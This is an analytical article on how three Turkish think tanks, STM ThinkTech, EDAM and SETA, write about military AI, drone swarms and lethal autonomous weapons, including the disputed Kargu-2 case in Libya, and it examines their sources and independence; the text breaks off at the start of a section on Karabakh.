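# STM ThinkTech, EDAM and SETA: Turkish think-tank research on military AI and autonomous weapons

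## The three institutes and the weapons they write about

STM ThinkTech, EDAM and SETA are Turkish research institutes whose publications include work on drones, military artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons. STM ThinkTech belongs to the arms maker STM. EDAM, the Centre for Economics and Foreign Policy Studies, is a small think tank in Istanbul. SETA, the Foundation for Political, Economic and Social Research, is a much larger one in Ankara and is close to the government. Turkey builds and exports these weapons, and the institutes' studies bear on a debate that diplomats have held in Geneva for more than a decade about how much of a decision to use force people may leave to a machine.

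### The weapons and the words for them

Most armed drones fall outside that argument. The Bayraktar TB2, the best-known Turkish model, is a remotely piloted aircraft. Software may hold it on course, but a crew on the ground watches the video from its camera, chooses a target and orders the release of a weapon. A lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without further human action. States still dispute the exact wording of the definition.

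Loitering munitions are harder to classify. A loitering munition, or "kamikaze drone", is a small armed drone that circles over an area and destroys itself when it strikes a target. An operator may guide it to the target by video, or software may find the target, and the same model can offer both modes. Someone who sees only the explosion cannot tell which mode was used.

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, so that nobody steers each one separately. Human control over decisions to use force is hardest to maintain with swarms, because one person can hardly follow twenty camera feeds at once. The main dispute is over how much control the law should require, and at which stage. A person who approves each strike exercises a good deal more control than a commander who only fixes the area, time and type of target in advance.

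States discuss LAWS under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) there has drafted elements of a possible instrument, but states have not agreed whether it should be legally binding, like a treaty or protocol, or only a declaration or set of guidelines. In the meantime, international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies and requires parties to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots complained in its *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* that the CCW talks had struggled while the technology was already in use.

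### STM ThinkTech and its owner

The committee that directs Turkish arms procurement set up STM by decree in 1991, according to Daily Sabah's *Turkish-developed UAVs get smarter with AI technology* (2018). The company was to supply systems engineering, project management and technical support to the armed forces and the state's procurement agency. That agency, now the SSB (Secretariat of Defence Industries), answers to the president of Türkiye, who also chairs the committee above it. The SSB plans and contracts for weapons, coordinates defence exports, and may found companies or buy into them.

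The SSB also owns 34 per cent of STM, according to the 2024 audit by the Turkish court of accounts (Sayıştay, 2025). The court gave the same figure for 2018 (Sayıştay, 2019). Its entries on the company do not name the holders of the other 66 per cent. Transparency International Defence & Security's *STM Savunma Teknolojileri Muhendislik ve Ticaret A.S* (2021) classes STM as a state-owned enterprise but lists the size of the state's share as unknown. The SSB's stake is a minority one, but the state created STM to meet the SSB's needs as a customer, so the tie is closer than the percentage suggests.

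STM launched ThinkTech on 23 November 2017 and presents it as Turkey's first technology-based think tank. Much of its work is paid consultancy. According to STM, ThinkTech built a model for NATO's Allied Command Transformation of how shocks such as mass migration or a large power cut would spread through civil and military systems. It also advised shotgun makers around Konya on joining the defence industry and built a model of national power with about 1,500 parameters. For the SSB, it ran two summer schools on defence policy, with 42 participants in all, and a conference in Gaziantep. It has also published more than 300 analyses and holds panels and "focus meetings" with experts. It writes for officials, companies and academics, and to some extent the public.

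STM describes the analyses as independent and objective. Individual analyses may be objective, but "independent" is hard to accept for a unit whose parent company sells weapons and whose clients include that company's part-owner. STM is franker about the purpose in a standing note in Turkish below STM ThinkTech's *The “Cold War” Era in Artificial Intelligence and Its Possible Consequences* (2021), where it explains that it opened the think tank to seek a globally competitive position in consultancy, with defence and security as the priority.

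In January 2018 Daily Sabah reported on a ThinkTech study of Turkish drones. The study stressed that Türkiye should acquire swarming drones that year, since the United States and China had shown prototypes in 2016 and 2017. The same article said that STM expected to prototype "flocks of highly smart UAVs" in 2018, so the company's researchers were recommending technology that STM already planned to build. The recommendation may still be right, and people who work near the engineers may well know more about swarms than outsiders do. But STM gains when readers accept it, and any legal limit on autonomous weapons could apply to STM's own products.

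### SETA

SETA's *About Us* page describes it as an independent, non-profit think tank founded in 2005, with offices in Ankara, Istanbul, Washington, Brussels and Berlin. SETA publishes on politics, security, the economy, media, law, energy and technology, runs courses for young researchers, and addresses both policymakers and the general public. It regularly covers defence. *Türk Savunma Sanayiinin Ekonomik Dönüşümü* (2026), a July report on the economics of the Turkish defence industry, presents arms production as having become a source of growth, technological change and international competitiveness as well as a matter of national security.

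Outside observers dispute whether SETA is "independent". DW's *Erdogan's AKP basks in glow of loyal think tank* (2019) reported that SETA received significant financing from the Albayrak family, citing information the German government had given to a member of parliament. Berat Albayrak, President Erdoğan's son-in-law, was then finance minister, and his brother Serhat headed the foundation. SETA declined to comment on its funding. DW was hardly neutral, since SETA had published a study that July with some thirty pages attacking DW's journalists. But the funding claim comes from the German government, and the evidence on personnel does not depend on DW.

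The Turkish government documents much of that evidence. The Directorate of Communications' official biography, *Prof. Burhanettin DURAN*, lists Duran as SETA's general coordinator from 2014 to 2024 and then as deputy foreign minister. He joined the president's council on security and foreign policy in October 2018, while he was still running SETA. He became the Presidency's Head of Communications in July 2025, as the directorate announced in *Burhanettin Duran appointed as Head of Communications* (2025). His predecessor, Fahrettin Altun, had also worked for SETA. Nebi Miş, by then SETA's general coordinator, attended the handover with the heads of the state broadcaster and the Anadolu news agency, according to the directorate's *Duran takes over as Head of Communications from Fahrettin Altun*.

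*The Uniformization of Think Tanks in Turkey*, a case study of SETA in the journal *SAGE Open*, classes the institute as a party-affiliated advocacy think tank. According to the study, SETA helps design the ruling AK Party's policies, supplies people to its bureaucracy and defends its decisions to the public. The appointments fit that description well. SETA's defence studies are therefore a good guide to how people around the government want others to see the arms programme, but are less useful for checking the claims made for it.

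### EDAM

EDAM also dates from 2005. The On Think Tanks directory entry *Ekonomi ve Dış Politika Araştırmalar Merkezi* names Sinan Ülgen as founder and records no institutional affiliation. A 16-member board runs the centre, which also has an advisory board of Turkish and European figures. According to its *Institutional and Legal Structure* page, EDAM relies on project funding, matching grants and institutional donations, and shares the cost of joint projects with partner organisations. The page names no donors, so readers cannot tell from it whether a particular funder had an interest in a particular study.

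EDAM's *Research Team* lists six people. The chairman, Tacan İldem, is a retired ambassador who represented Türkiye at NATO and served as a NATO assistant secretary general from 2016 to 2020. Ülgen, the director, is a former diplomat who worked on the customs union between Türkiye and the European Union. He also manages Istanbul Economics, a consultancy that advises international companies on political risk and regulation in Türkiye. The others work mainly on foreign policy, European affairs and migration, and none of the six gives weapons technology as a research field. EDAM still runs a research strand called "Defense Intelligence Sentinel" and a podcast called "Weapons over Coffee", and has published on artificial intelligence and middle powers.

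EDAM has closer ties to the diplomatic service, NATO and the European policy world than to the ruling party or the arms industry. These ties also give it a particular viewpoint, and its writers may well treat drones primarily as a question of alliances and military balance.

### The Kargu and the attack in Libya

STM's double role matters more because, besides software and ships, it makes the Kargu, a rotary-wing loitering munition that one soldier can carry and launch within a minute. According to the company, the Kargu flies for more than 30 minutes, reaches targets up to 10 kilometres away and carries either an anti-personnel or an armour-piercing warhead. The Turkish armed forces took it into service in 2018, and STM has since exported it to 15 countries.

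In March 2021 a UN Panel of Experts on Libya linked a version of this drone, the Kargu-2, to a March 2020 offensive near Tripoli in which forces of the UN-backed Government of National Accord routed troops loyal to Khalifa Haftar. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reproduces the key passage. The panel wrote that retreating troops and supply convoys "were hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aircraft or by lethal autonomous weapons systems "such as the STM Kargu-2", and by other loitering munitions. It added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets" with no data link between operator and munition, "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

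This passage does not establish that a drone chose its own target, though news media around the world took it as describing the first attack by a killer robot. Because of the "or", piloted drones could have carried out the attacks. "Remotely engaged" fits a human operator at least as well as an algorithm. The sentence about programming describes what the weapons could do but does not establish which mode anyone used that day. Even without a data link, an operator could have picked a target first and let the munition finish the flight alone. Only the word "find" implies that the drone looked for its own target.

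The sourcing is also thin. Aviation Week's *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode* pointed out that the report, which runs to more than 500 pages, attributes the claim to a single confidential source in a footnote. The Lieber Institute's legal analysis, *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), observed that the panel did not say for certain that such systems had killed anyone. KPBS (2021) made the same point and quoted the analyst Zachary Kallenborn, who thought a death in an autonomous attack would "likely" be the first known case of its kind. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, argued that states needed to settle the definitions because the questions would only get harder.

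STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied that the drone had attacked autonomously and stressed the role of "a manual operator pressing a button", The EurAsian Times reported. In Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021), Turkish military sources confirmed that Kargu-2s had flown in Libya several times, but denied that anyone had let artificial intelligence select and hit targets. İsmail Demir, then head of the SSB, acknowledged in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* that Türkiye could field such a capability, but insisted that its forces never engage a target they have not fully identified.

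These denials come from the maker, the maker's part-owner and the user, so they carry limited weight. But they concern how people used the weapon, and the panel's evidence on that point is weak. The two sides hardly disagree about what the weapon can do. *Artificial Intelligence*, a page on STM's website, credits the Kargu with "autonomous target recognition, tracking, and engagement". *Autonomy*, another page on the site, lists recognition, tracking and navigation but not engagement. The Kargu-2's presence in Libya is well supported, but an autonomous attack there is possible and unproved.

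### The swarm at EFES-2026

In 2026 STM advertised what it had denied in 2021, this time on a firing range. STM (2026) announced beforehand that a Kargu swarm would perform at EFES-2026, a large exercise of the Turkish armed forces near İzmir. STM (2026) later wrote that 20 Kargus took off on the night of 20 May under a single operator's control, flew themselves to the area, detected and classified targets, shared them over radio links and struck together with live anti-personnel warheads. The defence minister and the chief of the general staff watched. STM calls it the first live-ammunition attack by such a swarm in any military exercise.

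According to STM, its swarm software uses a cost function to score each drone's suitability for each task, based on inputs that may include battery level, distance and type of warhead. It then assigns tasks to raise the chance of success at the lowest cost. If the swarm loses a drone, the software passes its task to the substitute with the lowest cost. No central unit directs this, and STM says each drone can make mission decisions for itself.

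STM mentions an operator only when describing take-off. It does not say whether that person saw the targets before the strike, approved them or could have called off the attack. Güleryüz spoke of "the fully autonomous destruction of targets". This is consistent with his earlier remark about the button if the button launches the swarm, but then pressing it would not amount to choosing a target. If no one approved the strikes, the swarm fits the definition of LAWS given above.

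STM also claims that its drones can tell people from vehicles and attack according to the warhead they carry. This is a manufacturer's account of its own product, written partly for buyers. International humanitarian law requires a more difficult distinction, between a fighter and a civilian or a surrendering soldier, and success against prepared targets on a range is no evidence that the drones can make it.

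### What different kinds of evidence can show

STM ThinkTech mostly surveys published material and holds expert discussions. This work can show which technologies and dangers its writers and guests take seriously, and what they leave out, but not how a weapon performs in combat. EDAM and SETA also study particular wars and the growth of the defence industry. A good case study can link a weapon to the course of a campaign, but drones are always used alongside other forces, so their effect is hard to separate from that of artillery, jamming or a badly prepared enemy. Such studies often use footage of strikes, which seldom shows whether a person or a program chose the target.

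Türkiye's official statements and votes at the United Nations and in Geneva record what it has publicly accepted or refused, and readers can compare the institutes' arguments with them. A match would not prove that a think tank had influenced the government. The government could just as easily have influenced SETA and STM, whose leaders and owners overlap with the state.

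## STM ThinkTech's surveys and expert meetings

STM ThinkTech's writers mostly summarise foreign studies, press reports and company web pages in Turkish and add a short assessment. Their texts are a fair guide to what the institute wants Turkish officials and engineers to know about military AI. The emphasis of these texts changed between 2018 and 2024. The institute began by calling for a formal understanding among states and companies on how AI should develop, but its later texts have less about limits and more about Turkish products, including STM's.

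### The warning of 2018

STM ThinkTech's *Yapay Zekâ* (January 2018), a research report whose subtitle means "Beyond Human", covers what AI is and what it may become. Its best evidence is a survey in which 352 researchers estimated when machines would outperform people at various jobs. Much of the rest comes from news stories about famous people. In these stories, Ray Kurzweil expects immortality to come within reach in 2029, Elon Musk fears a third world war, and Mark Zuckerberg considers Musk irresponsible.

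The surveyed researchers expected machines to write school essays better than people by 2026, and saw a 50% chance that machines would outperform people in every job within 45 years. Language models were writing good school essays by 2023, and the 45-year estimate now looks much too long.

Meryem Ayas makes her argument at the end of the paper. She warns that someone might program an AI for a destructive purpose, or that an AI that has learned to improve itself might choose a destructive means to a good end, and that people might then be unable to stop it. Developers should therefore, in her view, keep AI traceable and controllable. Ayas adds that defence companies are racing to build autonomous systems, that this could end in a war of AIs, and that armed robots could reach the black market and become the Kalashnikovs of the future. She calls on states, politicians, companies and research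 bodies to agree on a formal common understanding without further delay.

The Kalashnikov comparison is apt because it concerns cheap weapons in many hands rather than a single superintelligent machine. But Ayas does not mention IHL or say what form the understanding should take or who should decide to fire. The report also does not mention that STM is one of the companies in the race. In the same month, the press reported on the ThinkTech study that urged Türkiye to acquire swarming drones that year. A state can, without contradiction, want a weapon until everyone agrees to limit it, but the report does not make that argument.

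### Machine speed and escalation

STM ThinkTech's *Nuclear Power Combined with Artifical Intelligence* (2018), published in November, introduces a summary of a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, on how AI might affect the risk of nuclear war. The World Economic Forum (2018) had presented the same study with a story from 26 September 1983, when a Soviet officer's computers falsely reported an American missile launch. The study's premise was that computers could lead people into devastating decisions, which is a different danger from killer robots. Requiring a human to approve every strike would not remove this danger, because that person could still act on a machine's bad advice.

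STM ThinkTech's *Nükleer Güç Yapay Zekâyla Birleşince*, the Turkish text of the note, describes how RAND divides experts into camps. The complacent think AI is very unlikely to manage tasks that could upset the nuclear balance, and expect an "AI winter", a period in which progress stalls. The alarmed rule out such a winter and regard superintelligence as inevitable. The institute's later summary of the note ends by calling on all nuclear powers to cooperate against the risk. This is the clearest arms-control proposal in these texts, and it would require nothing of Türkiye, which has no nuclear weapons.

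That later summary is part of STM ThinkTech's *Yapay Zekâ* (2020), a September digest in the institute's Outlook series. The digest presents foreign experts' opinions on AI in economics, education, health, climate, defence and ethics. The most useful passage in the defence chapter is about another RAND study, in which players used autonomous weapons in an imaginary future war among the United States, China, Japan and the two Koreas.

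In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems caused unplanned escalation. RAND also concluded that machines would understand human signals less well than people do, especially when one side wants to de-escalate. For example, if a government pulls its ships back a little to show restraint, an opposing officer may recognise the gesture, but a program that weighs only distance and firepower may register ships still within range and respond before anyone can correct it. Players could also show resolve by changing how much autonomy they gave their systems, which means that giving up human control can itself be a threat. One game cannot establish how likely such a war is, but it does identify a mechanism for escalation, and the digest repeats RAND's advice that planners should study this mechanism before they field the weapons.

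The digest is less careful about the state of the technology. It describes fully autonomous drones as already taking off, hitting targets and returning to base. A page later, two researchers from George Mason University explain that robots still lack the flexibility to deal with unforeseen conditions, and that soldiers treat them as remote-controlled cars. The digest does not reconcile these accounts.

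It discusses law mainly in relation to civilian technology. For cybersecurity, STM ThinkTech repeats its earlier advice that lawmakers should set technical standards, remove insecure products from the market, protect whistleblowers and consider human rights. The ethics chapter cites two researchers at the British foundation Nesta who think ethical codes will change little without regulation. It then repeats the 2018 warning about Kalashnikovs and a common understanding almost word for word. The institute had not developed the idea into a proposal for weapons in the more than two years since that warning.

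### The AI "Cold War"

The fullest of these texts on military AI is STM ThinkTech's *Yapay Zekâda “Soğuk Savaş” Dönemi ve Jeopolitik Alanda Olası Sonuçları* (September 2021), which has about 150 references. It examines whether the United States and China are fighting a cold war over AI, how armies use the technology, and how the race will affect international stability. Its stated aims are to supply the Turkish defence industry with ideas and to avoid adding another dystopian forecast about killer robots, though it acknowledges that there are strong arguments for such forecasts.

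STM ThinkTech uses "AI cold war" to mean a contest for technological superiority in which AI takes the place that nuclear weapons once had. It traces this contest from the American tariffs of 2018 through the bans on Huawei and ZTE to March 2021, when a US commission under the former Google chief Eric Schmidt recommended raising the budget for AI research from $2 billion to $32 billion by 2026. It also cites the political scientist Thomas Christensen, who denies that this is a cold war on the grounds that the United States and China are not fighting an ideological battle for third countries, have no opposing blocs of allies and cannot easily split the world economy. The economist Hung Tran answers that blocs are forming, with authoritarian states on one side and liberal ones on the other. STM ThinkTech takes neither side and concludes only that a race is under way, whether or not it is called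 a cold war.

The analysis cites two British academics, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who warn that even talk of a race can strengthen the politics of fear. Once a race starts, rivals also stop cooperating on questions that need international agreement. The analysis gives limits on machine autonomy as an example but does not propose any.

#### Weapons that decide alone

The writers acknowledge the fear of weapons that can decide to kill by themselves, but set it aside as a long-term danger. They state that people still command the unmanned vehicles now in use and make every decision, including the decision to destroy a target. This contradicts the previous year's digest. It also fits poorly with their next sentences, where they write that the first versions of vehicles that do not depend on people are beginning to appear.

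Inconsistent definitions add to the confusion. STM ThinkTech first explains that a person chooses the target in a semi-autonomous system, while the machine chooses it in an autonomous one. A few paragraphs later, it describes semi-autonomous weapons as ones that an operator can control remotely but that select targets themselves and can use force. A loitering munition that finds its own target is therefore autonomous under the first definition, but can count as semi-autonomous under the second if an operator can take over. This difference is central to the dispute about LAWS, and because the definitions conflict, a reader cannot tell which weapons the analysis includes in the long-term danger.

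Its distinction between automatic and autonomous systems is more helpful. An automatic system follows fixed rules and gives the same output for the same input, unless it breaks down. An autonomous system makes a statistical best guess, so it may behave differently when the same situation comes up again. This has a serious consequence for human control, which the analysis does not spell out. A commander who has watched an autonomous weapon pass a test knows less about what it will do next than one who has tested a machine with fixed rules.

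The writers say very little about law. Summarising a report written for the US Congress, they mention that AI may have a limited effect on war because letting it take decisions to kill would violate ethical and legal norms. They present the law there as one of several obstacles to the technology. IHL and the Geneva talks do not appear in the main text.

The analysis gets its one historical example of arms control wrong. In its account, the great powers agreed at The Hague in 1899 to ban the use of aircraft in war, the agreement lasted five years, and none of them tried to extend it. The 1899 declaration prohibited dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons and by similar new methods, and a second conference renewed it in 1907, although several major powers stayed out. The analysis compares today's distrust of military AI with the distrust of aircraft then, and the error makes a ban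 on a new weapon look more futile than it was.

#### Stability and Türkiye's place

STM ThinkTech says AI could either strengthen or weaken stability. Better surveillance could help nuclear powers monitor each other's activities and avoid false alarms, and AI could analyse satellite data to check whether states are keeping arms-control agreements. But automated decisions could leave no time for people to intervene, and fast systems could give an advantage to whoever attacks first. STM ThinkTech reports that many see autonomous weapons as the greatest risk, because governments may send these weapons into battle more readily when no soldiers are at risk, perhaps without proper safety tests.

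They also repeat a claim that autonomous weapons are offensive by nature. This is hard to reconcile with their own examples, which include air-defence systems and the automatic sentry guns on South Korea's border. The argument about speed is stronger because it also applies to defensive weapons.

The analysis assesses Türkiye's position in the race by comparing countries in four fields: command and surveillance, logistics, cybersecurity and autonomous weapons. Its evidence on Türkiye comes mostly from the SSB's product catalogue and the manufacturers' web pages. The catalogue lists more than 30 command and network systems, more than 20 unmanned aircraft, 16 unmanned ground vehicles and four unmanned vessels. These figures show that Turkish companies offer many products, but they do not measure how well the products work or how much AI they contain.

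The analysis is nevertheless confident about Türkiye's prospects. It describes AI as a "force multiplier" rather than a territory to seize, and argues that any country with computing infrastructure and trained experts can therefore have a say in it. It concludes that Turkish defence companies started in time and that Türkiye will have influence when the rules change. In 2018 the institute had relayed a forecast by the consultancy PwC that developing countries such as Türkiye would fall behind in AI. The analysis does not explain why that forecast no longer holds.

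It also does not say what Türkiye should do in negotiations. Its only clear recommendation is to follow the competition closely. It drops the earlier call for a common understanding and proposes no minimum level of human control and no rules for testing or exporting autonomous weapons.

### Swarms and edge computing

In 2021 the institute expected swarms to transform war eventually, but STM has since developed them faster than this suggested. STM (2025) released footage of six Kargus flying in formation and attacking together. TurDef's *Single-drone era ends as STM tests live swarm strike* reported a later trial at Polatlı, near Ankara, in which 20 Kargus hit their targets with live warheads. The exercise near İzmir in May 2026 then used the same number in a military setting.

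STM ThinkTech's *Sürü İHA Sistemleri* (2019) had already forecast the use of drone swarms in modern warfare. In a 2024 note, STM ThinkTech argues that a swarm can approach from several directions, converge on the enemy's centre of gravity and perhaps defeat the enemy quickly. It adds that drones can achieve very effective fire by sharing out targets among themselves. This is a sound military point, but sharing out targets this way also means that the operator no longer decides which drone attacks what.

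In another 2024 note, STM ThinkTech expects unmanned aircraft to dominate the skies within 10 to 15 years and thinks smaller states may give up costly manned aviation for them. STM ThinkTech's *Vurucu İHA Teknolojilerinde Küresel Eğilimler*, on trends in strike drones, takes its market forecast from a commercial research firm and cites an article about STM's own kamikaze drones.

STM ThinkTech's *Muharebe Alanında Savaş Nesnelerinin İnterneti ve Uç Yapay Zekâ Kullanımı* is about the "internet of battlefield things", a network that connects sensors, weapons, vehicles and equipment worn by soldiers. It also covers edge AI, which runs a model on the device itself instead of sending data to a distant computer. The paper lists the advantages of edge AI as quicker responses, less network traffic, lower power use, better privacy and the ability to work without an internet connection.

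That last advantage also carries a risk in a weapon. A drone that recognises targets with its own processor can continue when the enemy jams its radio link. But its operator can no longer monitor it or call it off, and it may carry on with the attack unless its designers have programmed it to abort when it loses contact. The paper does not discuss this risk, the law or escalation. It presents shorter decision cycles only as a benefit, although the institute had reported four years earlier that speed caused unplanned escalation in RAND's war game.

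### Digests, meetings and a model for NATO

A survey of foreign literature can be valuable. Much of this material is in English, and a Turkish official would learn a good deal from spending an hour on the 2021 analysis. But the quality of a survey depends on its sources, and these vary widely. The 2021 analysis draws on research institutes and reports for the US Congress. The paper on edge AI cites some military research, but also IBM, Red Hat, Nvidia, BlackBerry and a LinkedIn post, and most of those companies sell the technology.

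The institute also often cites its own publications, which can make a claim familiar without adding new evidence for it. The 2020 digest quotes the 2018 report, the 2021 analysis takes its definition of autonomy from an earlier ThinkTech text, and the 2024 note on swarms refers to the 2019 report.

The 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2021 reports carry a disclaimer that STM does not guarantee the contents are accurate or up to date. Companies often print such notices to avoid liability, so the disclaimer does not prove carelessness. But it leaves readers to check the contents themselves, and the error about The Hague suggests that they should.

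Expert meetings have a different weakness because the host picks the guests and the question. The theme of a November 2021 STM ThinkTech meeting was autonomous systems as force multipliers, which already assumes that the systems are useful. The institute had used the same phrase for AI in its analysis two months earlier. Such meetings can bring out practical knowledge that nobody has published, but agreement among the guests would be weak evidence that other experts agree.

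The resilience model that ThinkTech built for NATO is an exception because it is the institute's own analysis. ThinkTech used system dynamics, a method that represents a system as stocks, flows and feedback loops. A stock is a quantity that builds up or runs down, such as fuel in a tank, and flows are what add to it or reduce it. In a feedback loop, the level of a stock affects the flows that later change it.

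In an example with invented numbers, a hospital's generator has 1,200 litres of fuel at the start of a power cut. It burns 50 litres an hour and tankers bring 40, so the fuel lasts 120 hours. If the mobile phone masts fail after 24 hours, dispatchers cannot reach their drivers and deliveries drop to 20 litres an hour. The remaining 960 litres then fall by 30 an hour, and the generator runs out 56 hours into the power cut instead of 120.

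If the masts also need fuel from those tankers, fewer deliveries put more masts out of service, which reduces deliveries further in a reinforcing loop. A balancing loop counteracts the shortage. For example, officials see the tank running low and send army fuel trucks, which helps the hospital but leaves the army with less. Such a model lets NATO planners see how a civilian failure spreads to the armed forces and test where a spare generator would help most. Its results are only as good as the assumed rates and links, but other people can change those and run it again, which they cannot do with a digest of opinions. The model concerns resilience to shocks and does not address human control of weapons.

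### Objectivity and STM's own weapons

ThinkTech claims an "objective approach" on its website, and the disclaimer in the 2021 analysis says the text is not for advertising or business development. Yet in that analysis STM ThinkTech states that the Kargu and two other STM drones have proved effective in tests, citing STM's own product page. It also describes STM's swarm drones as able to learn and make decisions. The paper on edge AI presents another STM swarm project, Bumin, as a successful example of the internet of battlefield things, and praises STM's work on navigation without GPS. Neither text mentions a failed test or a limitation of an STM product.

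A survey of Turkish military AI could hardly leave out STM, and the institute also credits STM's competitors Aselsan and Havelsan. The omission of Libya is harder to excuse. The 2021 analysis appeared six months after the UN panel's report, when the Kargu-2 was at the centre of the international argument about autonomous weapons. The analysis names the drone, discusses weapons that kill without human orders and cites the war in Nagorno-Karabakh as proof that such weapons matter, but its main text never mentions Libya. The institute had a good case against the panel's evidence, and an independent institute would probably have made it, or at least told readers about the dispute.

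None of these texts is about regulating LAWS. The institute freely reports dangers from a race between great powers, nuclear weapons or AI in general, but says much less about the risks of the weapons its parent company sells.

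## EDAM's and SETA's case studies of drones, wars and industry

EDAM and SETA base their arguments mainly on wars in which Turkish forces or foreign customers have flown Turkish drones, and on the growth of the companies that build them. Readers can therefore check more of their claims against events than they can with STM ThinkTech's digests. Can Kasapoğlu, then EDAM's defence analyst, and Barış Kırdemir of the University of Warsaw wrote the most ambitious of these studies, published in June 2018, two years before the TB2 became famous.

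### The latecomer's opportunity

Kasapoğlu and Kırdemir (2018), in *The Rising Drone Power*, argue that robotics and AI give Türkiye a chance to overtake countries that industrialised earlier. These technologies were changing what wins wars, as gunpowder once had, and such changes can let the runners-up of the old era move ahead. Türkiye had largely missed out on the weapons of the industrial age. It was not a leading maker of fighters or bombers, and its own main battle tank, the Altay, was not yet ready. But it already built good small armed drones and guided munitions for them, and its manufacturers learned from the troops who used these weapons.

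The argument is weakest where it infers that a change in technology will change the ranking of countries. The paper mentions gunpowder but not which latecomers it helped, or how. Its own figures also show the United States, the old leader, ahead in drones, with the Pentagon's fleet growing from about 170 unmanned aircraft in 2001 to more than 11,000 by 2014. The argument holds up better if it claims only that a latecomer can win a part of the market that the leaders have neglected, as Türkiye did with the TB2. *Türkiye’s Growing Drone Exports*, a December 2023 commentary from the conflict research organisation Crisis Group, puts the TB2's price at around $5 million, against an estimated $20 million for the American MQ-9 Reaper. By then at least 26 states had Turkish drones.

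Kasapoğlu returned to the idea in a brief for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. By then he was a fellow at the Hudson Institute, also American, so the brief is not EDAM's work. Kasapoğlu and Özkaraşahin (2024), in *Turkey’s emerging and disruptive technologies capacity and NATO*, still think that missing the Industrial Revolution pushed Türkiye towards digital weapons, and cite the head of the drone maker Baykar in support. But they are more sceptical about how far this can go. The tank was still not in service. Skilled people were scarce, and educating engineers is harder to skip than a generation of fighter aircraft. A few established companies dominated the defence industry, and more than half of its gross value came from low- and medium-technology products.

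### Autonomy and the human operator

The 2018 report sorts weapons by the human role in using them. With a human "in the loop", an operator selects the target. With a human "on the loop", the machine detects and engages targets that fit a preset description while a person supervises, as in missile defence. With the human "out of the loop", the machine decides to engage with minimal human intervention. Kasapoğlu and Kırdemir include in this last group loitering munitions that find their own targets, such as Israel's radar-hunting Harpy. They are less definite about STM's Kargu and its fixed-wing counterpart Alpagu, which they describe as remotely controlled but with a fire-and-forget function and "significant autonomy".

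They see practical reasons for more autonomy. Remote control requires a lot of bandwidth and people (180 for one Reaper, by a count they cite), and every human decision adds delay. They also acknowledge that autonomous systems sometimes behave in ways nobody foresaw, and that these systems become harder to predict and control as humans become less involved.

The paper covers the law in one paragraph. According to the paper, international humanitarian law applies and states are discussing a ban, but even an agreed ban would leave the problem of preventing development, export and use. This is a fair point about enforcement, but it does not settle whether a ban would be right, and the paper takes no position on that.

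### Armed drones and Turkish casualties in Afrin

Most of the report's combat evidence comes from two Turkish operations in northern Syria. Euphrates Shield began in 2016, mainly against the Islamic State group, and Olive Branch followed in early 2018 against the YPG, the Kurdish militia that held Afrin. The report uses Euphrates Shield mostly to show the dangers Turkish forces faced. Anti-tank missiles and roadside bombs threatened armoured vehicles, and shoulder-fired missiles made it risky for aircraft to fly below 10,000 to 15,000 feet.

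Kasapoğlu and Kırdemir make a much stronger claim about Olive Branch. They write that it could not have gone so "flawlessly" without armed drones, and that Turkish casualties would have been much higher without intensive use of unmanned systems. They report that TB2s flew more than 4,000 hours and that, of the 3,391 fighters "eliminated" in the campaign, the drones killed 449 directly and found the targets for strikes that killed another 680. The flight hours come from the state news agency Anadolu, and the breakdown of deaths comes from a commentary it published.

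If the figures are right, TB2s made a large contribution, firing the weapon in about 13 per cent of the enemy deaths and playing some part in a third. But figures for enemy deaths can't establish the claim, which is about Turkish deaths. The report gives no total for Turkish deaths in the operation and nothing to compare it with.

Any comparison has to start with the jets, helicopters, artillery and unarmed drones that Türkiye would still have had without armed drones. An unarmed drone could have found the targets in the 680 cases, so the argument for arming drones rests on the 449, and a jet could have hit some of those. The paper makes a claim about "armed drone capabilities" in one sentence and about "unmanned systems" in the next, as if the two claims were the same.

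Comparing assaults within Olive Branch would show the effect of drones on casualties better than comparing the operation with Euphrates Shield, which the same army fought a year or so earlier against a different enemy and on different ground. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15 Turkish soldiers died in 60 assaults with drones overhead, and five died in ten assaults without them. Drones would then seem to halve the risk, from one death for every two assaults to one for every four. But if low cloud kept the drones away, it probably hampered jets and helicopters too, and the comparison would measure the effect of air support as a whole. Commanders may also have saved the hardest assaults for clear days, which would make drones look less useful than they were. The count would also need to include the Syrian fighters who advanced with the Turkish army, since sending them in first also reduces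 Turkish casualties.

The claim is still plausible. In early February 2018 an anti-tank missile killed five Turkish soldiers in their armoured vehicle, and Türkiye also lost an attack helicopter and its two crew. Losing a drone would not have killed a crew. Armed drones probably saved some Turkish lives in Afrin, but "much higher" is a guess.

The evidence on civilians is even thinner. The report describes one strike, on 22 February 2018, in which Turkish artillery hit an arms convoy and spared civilian vehicles nearby, and infers that drones "apparently" helped. The video came from the armed forces, who would have had reason to choose strikes that spared civilians, because the report explains that Türkiye circulated drone footage to counter what it regarded as YPG disinformation.

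SETA has come closer to systematic measurement. *The Role and Effects of UAVs in the Fight against Terrorism* (Düz and Üzen, 2023) uses two databases to examine how drones affected the organisation, command, resources and tactics of the PKK, the Kurdish armed group that has fought the Turkish state since 1984. One is the Terrorism Analysis Platform, which Sibel Düz has coordinated since 2019, and the other records enemies killed. Data covering many years are more informative than data from one campaign, but the study still has to separate the effects of drones from those of raids, informers and ground operations in the same period. A record of enemy deaths also cannot show how many Turkish soldiers would have died without drones.

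### Karabakh in April 2016

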